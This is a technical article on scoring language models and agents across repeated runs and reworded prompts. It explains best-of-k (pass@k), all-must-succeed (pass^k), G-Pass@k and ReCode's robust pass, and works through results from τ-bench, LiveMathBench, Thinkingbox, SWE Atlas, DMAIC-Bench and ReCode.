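# Worst-case and best-of-k scores for language models: requiring success on every variant and every run

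## What do best-of-k, average and all-must-succeed scores count?

A benchmark for a language model is a set of tasks, each with an automatic check that marks an attempt as a success or failure. The check may run unit tests on a program or compare the model's answer to a mathematics question with the known answer. For an agent (a model that acts through software tools), it may inspect the state of a database after the agent has dealt with a customer. Most published results give one percentage per model, the share of tasks it got right.

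That percentage leaves out two sources of variation. Language models usually sample their output at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail the identical task on the next. Results can also depend on how the task is worded, and a model that solves one version may fail another that is worded equally well.

Evaluators run the model several times on the same prompt, change the prompt, or both, which gives them several marks for each task instead of one. To combine these marks, they can average them, give credit if any attempt succeeded (best-of-k), or give credit only if every attempt succeeded (the worst-case rule). The same marks can produce a score near 100% under best-of-k and near zero under the worst-case rule.

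### One task as a table

Suppose a task asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. An evaluator words the request in three equivalent ways and runs the model four times on each. Each wording is a variant, each attempt is a run, and the three variants form a group. A run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Variant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
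| Reworded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded, with a typing error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each score reduces this table to one number. Average success is the fraction of entries that are 1s, which is ten out of twelve, or 0.83. Under a best-of-four rule, a row passes if it has at least one success, and every row does. Under an all-four rule, a row passes only if it has no failures, and only the row for the original wording passes.

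The evaluator can also read down the columns. The all-variants score uses one run of each variant and gives credit if the whole column is 1, so this task passes on run 1 and fails on run 2. The all-variants-all-runs score requires all twelve entries to be 1, so this task scores 0. Robust pass, a score from work on code generation, combines the two directions by giving credit if at least one column is all 1s. Under each rule, the benchmark's headline figure is the mean of the per-task scores.

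Other authors arrange the table differently or use other terms. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) puts attempts in the rows and whole tasks in the columns, and calls a task an "instance" and a run a "sample". Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) calls a run a "trial", and papers on coding agents often call it a "rollout".

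### Four things called a seed

The word "seed" is more confusing because papers use it for at least four things. In ordinary programming, a seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same "random" choices.

The perturbation seed is one such number. It determines which changed prompt a variant-making program produces, for example by setting which word the program swaps or where it puts a typing error. *ReCode* (2022), a framework for testing the robustness of code-generating models, used five seeds for each type of perturbation to make five datasets. Each new perturbation seed adds a row to the table.

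The decoding seed fixes how the model samples its output, and each new seed adds a column. How much the columns differ depends partly on a setting called temperature. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in principle every column is identical. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, so the columns differ more.

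A "seed question" is the original problem from which an evaluator makes the variants, not a number. The training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing it produces a different model, which needs a new table of results.

Only the perturbation seed and the decoding seed matter for the scores described here, and varying one is no substitute for varying the other. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) used five perturbed prompts per problem and one generation for each, because its aim was to see how small changes to the input affect the model. It argues that five generations from one prompt would mostly have captured decoding randomness. That seems right, but each generation still depends on one draw of the decoding seed, so a single 0 in the results may come from the wording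 or from bad luck.

### The three events

A single row contains repeated runs of one prompt, and each run succeeds with probability p. For that row, each score is the probability of an event.

| Score | Event | Value for independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | one run succeeds | p |
| pass@k | at least one of k runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | all k runs succeed | p^k |

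If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is p^k. Swapping successes and failures turns pass@k into one minus pass^k. Both scores equal p at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is 0 or 1.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three trials, the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is above 98%. Over ten trials, the chance of succeeding every time drops to under 6%, and the chance of at least one success is practically 100%.

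These formulas assume that the runs are independent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore require evaluators to reset the trials for both scores, so that nothing carries over from earlier attempts to later ones. For example, if an agent cancels an order in its first run, the order must not already be cancelled when the second run begins.

Evaluators compute pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula gives a different answer, as a toy example from Milletarì and Kundu shows. Three quarters of the tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8, so the average is 0.35. The correct pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.008 + 0.25 × 0.512, or about 0.13, but cubing the average gives 0.04, less than a third of that. For pass@3, the shortcut overestimates the score, giving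 0.73 instead of 0.61. The caret in pass^k is therefore part of the name and does not mean raising a benchmark's average score to the power k.

### Counting subsets of the observed runs

Nobody knows p, of course. An evaluator has n runs of a task, c of which succeeded, and must estimate the scores from those two numbers. The standard method is a pair of counting estimators. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

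- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas cover every possible set of k runs from the n that the evaluator observed. The first gives the share of those sets with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded. If there are fewer than k successes (or failures) to choose from, the corresponding C is zero.

Take ten runs with eight successes, and let k be 3. Average success is 0.80. There are C(10,3) = 120 sets of three runs. Of these, 56 contain three successes, 56 contain two successes and a failure, and 8 contain one success and both failures. No set contains three failures, because the model only failed twice. So the estimate of pass@3 is 120/120 = 1, and the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.47. The same ten runs give these values for other k:

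| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, k equals n, so the only set is the complete row of the outcome table. The estimators then depend only on whether that set contains any success and whether it contains any failure.

An estimated pass@3 of 1 doesn't make three failures in a row impossible. If the true p were 0.8, three fresh runs would all fail about once in 125 tries. Ten runs with two failures can't show this, because any three of them include a success. Milletarì and Kundu confirm that, when runs are independent, the counting estimators are right on average, with expected values of exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. A plug-in estimate, which puts c/n straight into these formulas, gives 0.99 and 0.51 here. It is biased because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement,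 so it can count the same run twice.

We can also calculate this without large numbers by drawing three runs from the ten, one at a time, without putting them back. The first is a success with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is a success with probability 7/9, and if both are, the third is a success with probability 6/8. The product is again 0.47.

### Where the two names came from

Best-of-k scoring developed in code generation. It makes sense there when a machine can test the programs, because it can then discard the bad attempts and keep a good one.

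Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated human-written, line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs. They measured "success rate at B", the share of examples for which the system found an accepted program within B trials, each trial being one round of compiling and testing. The best version reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with roughly a quarter when the system used only its top translation of each line. The basic search tried candidate programs in order from most to least probable, rather than drawing them at random.

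In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited the pass@k metric to Kulal's group and gave it the form most people now use. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Generating k programs per problem and checking whether any passed gave scores that could vary a lot, so they generated 200 programs per problem and used the counting estimator for k up to 100.

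"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" explains that pass@k can be read as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. Its results are now dated, but they show how much the oracle contributes. Codex-S, a version of the paper's model, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability instead, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%.

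A customer phoning an airline gets one attempt, with no such oracle to pick a success out of 100. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* (also written tau-bench), proposed pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", for this situation. It requires all k runs of a task to succeed. They considered pass@k suitable for discovering solutions and wanted a counterpart for reliability. In their benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, and looks up and changes records under the company's policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight of eight runs only about 25% of the time.

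In τ-bench, a column also includes a little of the variation that belongs to a row. The simulated customer gets the same instructions in every run, but its messages are sampled, so the agent sees slightly different phrasings each time. Yao and colleagues consider this an advantage, since pass^k then also covers variation in conversations that mean the same thing.

### Easy to confuse, and often used loosely

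pass@k and pass^k differ by one character, and the character is fragile. A superscript that gets lost in copying turns pass^k into "passk", which could be either. Since the two scores move in opposite directions as k grows, a mix-up is a serious error, and the safest habit is to look for the words "at least one" or "all" near the definition.

Descriptions of pass@k can also mislead, and they have become looser as the metric has spread well beyond code (*LUMOS* (2026) calls it a standard metric in mathematical reasoning). *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) correctly defines an at-least-one score but then describes its k axis in terms of "how reliably" the model solves a question, which is much closer to what pass^k measures. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) refers to the "top k" candidates, which implies a ranking,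 although the estimator it uses treats every set of k samples alike.

A worse mistake, which Jiang and colleagues describe in some implementations, is to set n to the number of unit tests for a single submission and c to the number that passed. One program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and another that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, though each is a single failed attempt. Their evidence comes mostly from their own synthetic benchmark, so it shows how large the error can be but gives little indication of how common it is.

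The name of their corrected score, "reliability@k", is also misleading, because the score still uses the at-least-one formula, now applied to independent runs. They used eight runs per task and k = 5. With those settings, an agent that fails half its runs on every task would get a reliability@5 of 1 and a pass^5 of 0.

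## How far apart do these scores fall when the same task is run repeatedly?

An average success rate of 50% is compatible with almost any gap between pass@8 and pass^8. If a model always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%, because every run of a given task has the same result. A model with a 50% chance of success on every task also averages 50%, but its chance of failing eight times in a row is 0.5^8, about 0.4%, so its pass@8 is 99.6%. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is the same, so its pass^8 is 0.4%.

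Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows four ways of spreading p over the tasks, all with the same average.

| How p is spread over the tasks | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 50% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| All at 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

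### Bounds from the average alone

The first and last rows are the limits of what can happen, and this holds for any average, not only 50%. Write m for the average of p over the tasks. The curve p^k bends upwards (it is convex), so it never dips below a straight line that touches it at one point. Take the line that touches it at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

Averaging both sides over the tasks gives pass^k on the left. On the right, the average of p − m is zero, so the last term vanishes and m^k remains. Pass^k is therefore at least m^k.

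The same argument works for failures. The average of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − m)^k, and pass@k is one minus that average, so pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

The limits on the other side need no calculus. Succeeding k times is never more likely than succeeding once, and getting at least one success in k tries is never less likely than getting one in a single try. Put together:

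m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

The scores reach the two outer limits exactly when every task has the same p, and the two inner limits exactly when every p is 0 or 1.

If V is the variance of p over the tasks, pass^2 equals m² + V and pass@2 equals 2m − m² − V. Making the tasks more unequal while keeping the average the same therefore raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. For larger k, m and V no longer determine the scores, which depend increasingly on how many tasks have p very close to 0 or 1. As k grows, pass^k falls toward the share of tasks that the model never fails, and pass@k rises toward the share that it can solve at all, so the gap between them approaches the share of tasks with mixed results.

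### Reading a fall from 61% to 25%

τ-bench's results for GPT-4o are from 2024 and say nothing about current agents, but they are a good first test of these bounds. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's average success was about 61% and its pass^8, for which Yao and colleagues give the counting estimator, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The real figure is about twelve times that, so GPT-4o must have found some tasks much easier than others.

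The bounds also reveal misprints. The introduction to *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a paper on agents and long tasks, gives GPT-4o's result as 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8. The 25% is pass^8 mislabeled as pass@8, which is never lower than pass@1.

It is harder to work out how much the success rate varied between tasks, because very different distributions fit both numbers. In one, GPT-4o always solves a quarter of the tasks and has p = 0.48 on the rest. In another, it has p = 0.88 on 69% of the tasks and never solves the remaining 31%. Both give an average of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%, but pass@8 would be above 99% in the first case and 69% in the second. In the first case, GPT-4o can solve every task but needs to become more consistent, while in the second it is already fairly consistent on the tasks it can solve but cannot solve almost a third of the total. Reporting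 only pass@1 and pass^k doesn't distinguish these cases, and pass@k can be calculated from the same runs.

A task with ambiguous instructions or a wrong answer key may have p close to 0 for every model, which makes the benchmark look more like the all-or-nothing population than it should. To guard against this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a zero or low success rate.

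In τ-bench, the simulated customer's wording also varies between runs, so the p behind its figures averages over possible conversations as well as the agent's own sampling. A task can have mixed results because the agent is erratic or because it handles some of the customer's phrasings but not others.

### Scores between "at least one" and "all"

Requiring eight successes out of eight is harsh, and requiring one out of eight is lenient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a score with an adjustable requirement, called G-Pass@k. It has a threshold, written τ (no relation to τ-bench), between 0 and 1. Out of k runs, at least τk must succeed, rounded up to a whole number. With n runs and c successes, the estimate for one task is

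G-Pass@k_τ ≈ Σ C(c, j) · C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k), summed over all j from ⌈τk⌉ upwards

Each term is the share of k-run sets that contain exactly j successes, so this is the counting estimator with an adjustable pass mark, τ. At τ = 1, only the j = k term remains, which gives pass^k. As τ approaches 0, one success is enough, which gives pass@k.

In the earlier example of ten runs with eight successes, G-Pass@3 is 0.47 if all three must succeed, 0.93 if two must, and 1.00 if one must.

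To get back to a single number, Liu and colleagues average over the stricter half of the range and call the result mG-Pass@k. For k = 16 it is the mean of eight scores, which require at least 9, 10, and so on up to 16 successes. That amounts to a simple rule for partial credit. A set of 16 runs with eight successes or fewer earns nothing, and each success beyond the eighth earns an eighth of a point, so 12 out of 16 is worth half a point. (The published sum only works out neatly for even k. At k = 3, a perfect model would get 0.67.)

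They tested these scores on LiveMathBench, a bilingual set of mathematics problems they assembled from competitions and examinations. They ran each model 48 times on every question and estimated the scores for k = 16 from those runs. They also report greedy accuracy, from a single answer at temperature 0. The models date from 2024 and the start of 2025, so the scores are out of date. All figures in the table are percentages.

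| Model | Greedy | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 | mG-Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 40.1 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B | 67.7 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 54.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 31.0 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 41.6 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 36.4 |

QwQ-32B-Preview leads DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B by five points on greedy accuracy but trails it by more than 14 when all 16 runs must succeed. At least part of this reversal may come from the change in decoding. Greedy accuracy scores one answer per question under a different decoding setting and isn't the average of the 48 sampled runs. With sampling, DeepSeek's model is already ahead when only 8 of 16 runs must succeed. I would therefore be careful about concluding that QwQ is the more capable model and DeepSeek's the more reliable one.

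The other two rows show a cleaner reversal because it appears within the sampled runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Mistral Large by more than 16 points at a pass mark of 8 of 16 runs, but trails by two points at 16 of 16. Mistral Large's score barely changes as the pass mark rises, so it must have been correct on nearly every run for most of the questions it could solve. Gemini could solve many more questions, but much less reliably.

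Even the two strict scores can rank models differently. Liu and colleagues write that Mistral Large is weaker and less stable than the smaller Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Mistral Large does score lower on mG-Pass@16, at 36.4 against 37.8, but it scores higher when success is required on all 16 runs, at 32.9 against 29.0.

The gap between best-of-16 and all-16 scores is wider on harder questions. Liu and colleagues report separate results for two parts of LiveMathBench, labelled CCEE and WLPMC. QwQ-32B-Preview's best-of-16 score (pass@16) is nearly the same on both, at 92.3% on CCEE and 88.4% on WLPMC, so the two sets would look about equally difficult by that measure alone. But its greedy accuracy drops from 86.4% on CCEE to 27.3% on WLPMC, and its all-16 score drops from 55.0% to 11.7%.

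### Same average, opposite spread

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent illustration of the bounds. It introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 office tasks in which an agent handles requests sent to a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk or a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state with no extra changes, and 30 of the tasks also have requirements for the agent's closing message. The paper tests 18 models, running each 20 times on every task and resetting the database each time.

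These runs aren't identical prompts either. The user's opening message is always the same, but another language model samples the later ones.

The table shows seven of the models. The two columns of counts add up to fewer than 507 because the remaining tasks had mixed results.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
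| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score less than one point apart on single runs (pass@1). With 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 solves 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest figure of all 18 models, while Astra solves 71.0%. If all 20 attempts must succeed (pass^20), Astra scores 46.9% and Kimi-K3 17.6%. Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

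This is possible because Kimi-K3 has mixed results on 408 tasks, about 80% of the benchmark, while Astra has them on 129, about a quarter. On their mixed tasks, the two models succeed at similar rates, in roughly 55% of runs for Kimi-K3 and 50% for Astra. Kimi-K3's mixed tasks include many that Astra never solves and probably many that Astra always solves.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 show the same pattern less strongly. Their average scores are about a point apart, but Opus 5 has 113 more tasks that it solves on every run, while GPT-5.4 has 61 more that it solves at least once.

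The pass@20 column uses the counting estimator. For pass^20, Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate, (c/20)^20 averaged over tasks, because the counting estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than 20 successes and so separates weak models poorly. A task with 19 successes out of 20 scores 0.36 under the plug-in estimate. With 20 runs and k = 20, the counting estimate is the share of tasks solved in every run. For Kimi-K3, that is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%, compared with 17.6% under the plug-in estimate. For Astra, the counting estimate is 45.6% and the plug-in estimate is 46.9%.

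Opus 5's row doesn't seem to follow the stated method. Its published score of 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, which suggests that someone used the counting estimate for that model alone. Using the plug-in estimate instead wouldn't change the top of the ranking, because it could only raise Opus 5's score. The choice of estimate does matter lower down, where Kimi-K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the published pass^20 even though Opus 4.6 has a perfect record on two more tasks.

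A score that requires success on all 20 runs is also sensitive to anything else that can go wrong in them. Li and colleagues count software and connection errors as failed runs. In a sample of 9,157 conversations they audited, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. If that rate applied evenly to every model and task, an agent that never made a mistake would still pass only about 87% of the tasks on all 20 runs. Its pass@20 score would barely change, because pass@20 requires only one success per task.

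A second problem is that the simulated user sometimes makes things up. Two language models acting as judges flagged 6.3% of its messages as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked, so the true rate is probably lower. Both problems lower pass^20, but neither comes close to explaining the 29-point difference between Astra and Kimi-K3.

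### Coding and data analysis with three runs

Running every task 20 times is impractical for most evaluators, and three runs is a common choice. When n and k are both 3, the counting estimates are simply the share of tasks with at least one success and the share with three successes.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks. In 124 tasks the agent answers questions about a body of code, in 90 it writes tests, and in 70 it reorganises code without changing what the code does. The strongest combinations were GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, which averaged 43.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which averaged 41.9%. Each solved 29.2% of the tasks on all three runs. If GPT-5.4 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^3 would have been 0.435^3, or 8%, so here too most of the successes come from tasks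 that the agent solves regularly.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe a relative fall of 30 to 50% from pass@1 to pass^3 for the best configurations. GPT-5.4's score, for example, falls by 14 points, a third of its pass@1 score.

GPT-5.4 also ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal setup whose only tool is a command line. Its average there was 38.0%, more than five points lower than in Codex. Its pass^3 was 28.9%, practically the same, so Codex was hardly more reliable despite its higher average. Codex seems to have added about one task to those GPT-5.4 solved in all three runs, and the rest of its higher average came from tasks solved once or twice. The confidence intervals of the two averages overlap slightly, so the true gap may be smaller than it looks.

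Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader. In SWE Atlas, a language model checks each answer against a list of requirements, and every mandatory item must pass. If the grader passes a borderline answer in two runs and fails it in the third, the task does not count as solved under pass^3.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small gap between the two scores can be a bad sign. Each of 13 agents attempted each of 97 data-analysis tasks three times. The tasks are based on quality-control projects in industry, and the agent must check at several points whether the next analysis is still valid. For example, analysing the defect rate is pointless if inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are defective. The right course is to carry on in 48 tasks, switch to a different analysis in 18, and stop early in 31. An attempt succeeds if every such decision is correct.

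Across the agents, pass@3 ranged from 23 to 37% and pass^3 from 10 to 29%, both counted directly from the three attempts. Peng and colleagues report the scores by type of task. When the types are pooled, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash have the highest pass@3, at 37% each, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra has the highest pass^3, at 29%, compared with 22% and 20% for the two GLM models.

On the 31 tasks where the agent should stop early, Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 are the same because it solved the same 10 tasks on every attempt. Kimi-K3 solved 11 at least once but only three every time. Both models behave much as they did in Thinkingbox, although the work is completely different.

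On the 18 tasks that call for a different analysis, the gap disappears for another reason. Eight of the 13 agents solved none of these tasks in three attempts, so their pass@k and pass^k scores are both zero. The gap between the two scores measures how often results are mixed, so it can also be small when an agent fails consistently.

The scoring rule may have contributed to this. Running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent's report leaves out the result. When experts reviewed 32 failures in which the agent should have stopped or switched, 15 of the reports had withheld the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. Under a rule that is too strict for a task, the agent can fail every attempt, which makes the task look impossible.

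### Longer tasks

p differs between tasks partly because longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. In the simplest model, each step fails independently with probability ε, and a single failure makes the whole run fail. A task with T steps then has p = (1 − ε)^T, and the chance that k runs all succeed is (1 − ε)^(kT), so requiring k successes is the same as requiring one success on a task k times as long. If ε is 1%, a run of a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time, and eight runs all succeed about 2% of the time.

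Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, which this model does not account for. Errors also cluster, as Khanal and colleagues point out, because an agent that has become confused tends to stay confused.

One study of the effect of task length used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four equal groups by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two setups, one of which gave the agent an additional memory. This produced 23,392 completed runs.

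Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.0% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for the steps an agent completed, weighted by importance. Between the shortest and longest tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Their explanation for this difference is that the hours a person needs and the number of actions an agent needs can be very different.

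None of these figures is a pass^3 score. The paper defines a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, but it summarises each model with a slope calculated from partial credit. An agent that completes four fifths of the work on every run scores 0.8 for partial credit and zero for pass^3.

On the shortest tasks, where average success is 76.3%, pass^3 can be anywhere from 44% to 76%. On the longest, where the average is 52.0%, it can be anywhere from 14% to 52%. Because these ranges overlap, the lower average on the longest tasks makes a lower pass^3 likely but not certain.

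Khanal and colleagues also divide the variance in success rates among tasks of half an hour to two hours by the variance among the shortest tasks. They introduced this ratio to measure how task length amplifies random failures. It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for those in the middle, a result they call counterintuitive.

It is less surprising once we separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the largest possible variance between tasks, but its results are the same on every run. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its success rates there hardly vary, and the ratio rises sharply when it fails some of the long ones. A weaker model already has mixed results on the short tasks, so its ratio rises less. Since pass^2 equals m² + V, where m is the average success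 rate and V is the variance between tasks, a larger V at the same m makes an agent more likely to repeat its successes.

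## How is a model scored when every perturbed variant must pass?

Running one prompt many times shows how much a model's results depend on sampling. An evaluator can fix the sampling and vary the prompt to see how much the results depend on the prompt. *ReCode* does this for code generation, and later studies of code models have reused its scores.

One of its examples comes from InCoder-6B, a code model from 2022. When asked to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, the model wrote a correct one-line function. When the request was paraphrased, it wrote the same line with "equal" replaced by "not equal", which gives the wrong answer for every list. In another example, an extra blank line at the end of a half-written function made a larger model leave out one of the cases the function had to handle.

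### Changing the prompt

ReCode starts from two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP (974 short exercises). It changes four parts of the prompt, including the docstring, which is the plain-English description at the top of a function.

| Part changed | Examples | Transformations | Changed prompts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | typing errors, synonyms, translation into German and back | 10 | 38 |
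| Function name | find_char_long becomes findCharLong, two letters swap places | 6 | 26 |
| Code syntax | a variable gets a new name, a "for" loop becomes a "while" loop, code that never runs appears | 6 | 22 to 26 |
| Code format | extra blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, a long line split in two | 6 | 10 |

The abstract mentions over 30 transformations, but the ones in the results add up to 28.

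Most of the docstring and function-name transformations are random. For example, the typing-error transformation replaces each character with 5% probability. For each random transformation, ReCode makes s versions of each prompt, one per perturbation seed, and its main results use s = 5. Other transformations, such as translating into German and back, always give the same result, so they produce one version. The last column is therefore lower than five times the number of transformations.

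Every change is meant to preserve the meaning of the task, and the Amazon-led ReCode paper used human annotators to check this. The program that makes the variants leaves function names, variable names and types in the docstring unchanged, because a typo in one of them could change what the code has to do.

Syntax and format changes require existing code, so for these two categories the team added the first half of the correct solution to the prompt and asked the model to finish it. This makes the tasks much easier even before any perturbation, so each category needs its own unperturbed score as a baseline.

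### Three scores

The model answers every version, and unit tests decide whether each answer is correct. A task counts as solved only if the model solves all s versions. The general formula allows for n runs of each version. Let r be the number of sample positions (first run, second run and so on) at which all s versions are correct. Then, averaged over tasks:

RP_s@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

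This is the counting estimator for pass@k, with r in place of the number of successes. ReCode's main tables use greedy decoding, so n and k are both 1. Robust pass is then simply the all-variants score. (With k above 1 it becomes a mixture of "all" and "at least one", which the next section deals with.)

The other two scores compare the variants with the original prompt. Robust Drop is the relative loss:

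RD_s@k = (pass@k on the original prompts − RP_s@k) / pass@k on the original prompts

With one greedy answer per prompt, Robust Relative is the fraction of all tasks where the model's result changes in either direction, so a lower score is better. A task counts as changed if the model solves the original but fails at least one perturbed variant, or fails the original but solves at least one variant.

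Here is an example with five tasks and three versions of each.

| Task | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | All three solved? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | none |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | none |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | lost |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | gained |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | none |

The model solves three of the five original prompts, so its unperturbed score is 0.6. It solves all three versions of A and B, so RP_3@1 is 0.4. Robust Drop is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 33%. C and D changed, so Robust Relative is 2/5, or 40%.

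The model also succeeds on nine of the 15 changed prompts, so its ordinary pass rate is still 0.6. The 33% drop comes entirely from requiring three successes per task where the original score required one. Readers therefore need to know which of the two rates is meant by a claim that a model "loses a third of its performance under perturbation".

The s versions don't include the original prompt, so a model can solve all of them and still fail the original. If the model had done this on task E, robust pass would rise to 0.6 and Robust Drop would be zero, even though results had changed on three of the five tasks. Robust Drop can also be negative. CodeGen-2B-mono, one of the smaller models in the study, solved 23.2% of the original HumanEval tasks and 25.0% after the docstrings were changed to the past tense.

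### The 2022 results

ReCode tested nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families. The strongest was CodeGen-16B-mono. All nine are long obsolete, so the results matter mainly for what they show about the scores.

| Part changed | HumanEval: original → all variants | Drop | Relative | MBPP: original → all variants | Drop | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.305 → 0.128 | 58% | 35% | 0.407 → 0.163 | 60% | 47% |
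| Function name | 0.305 → 0.213 | 30% | 20% | 0.407 → 0.279 | 31% | 25% |
| Code syntax | 0.549 → 0.159 | 71% | 47% | 0.571 → 0.038 | 93% | 67% |
| Code format | 0.549 → 0.354 | 36% | 25% | 0.571 → 0.403 | 29% | 25% |

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so we can convert these figures to counts. The model solved 50 tasks with the original docstring and 21 with every changed one. Robust Relative was 35.37%, or 58 tasks. If no task that failed with the original docstring passed on all 38 variants, which seems a fair guess, then 29 tasks were lost and 29 were gained.

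The model solved about 79 of the 164 tasks (48%) on at least one of the 39 prompts. It solved 13% on every changed prompt and 30% on the original. Repeated runs produce the same kind of spread between "at least one" and "all", but here greedy decoding removes sampling randomness.

For function names, the same calculation gives 15 tasks lost and 17 gained, so changing the name probably didn't make the problems much harder for the model. It seems more likely that many tasks were borderline, and almost any change to the prompt could affect whether the model solved them. For syntax, by contrast, 64 tasks were lost and 13 gained.

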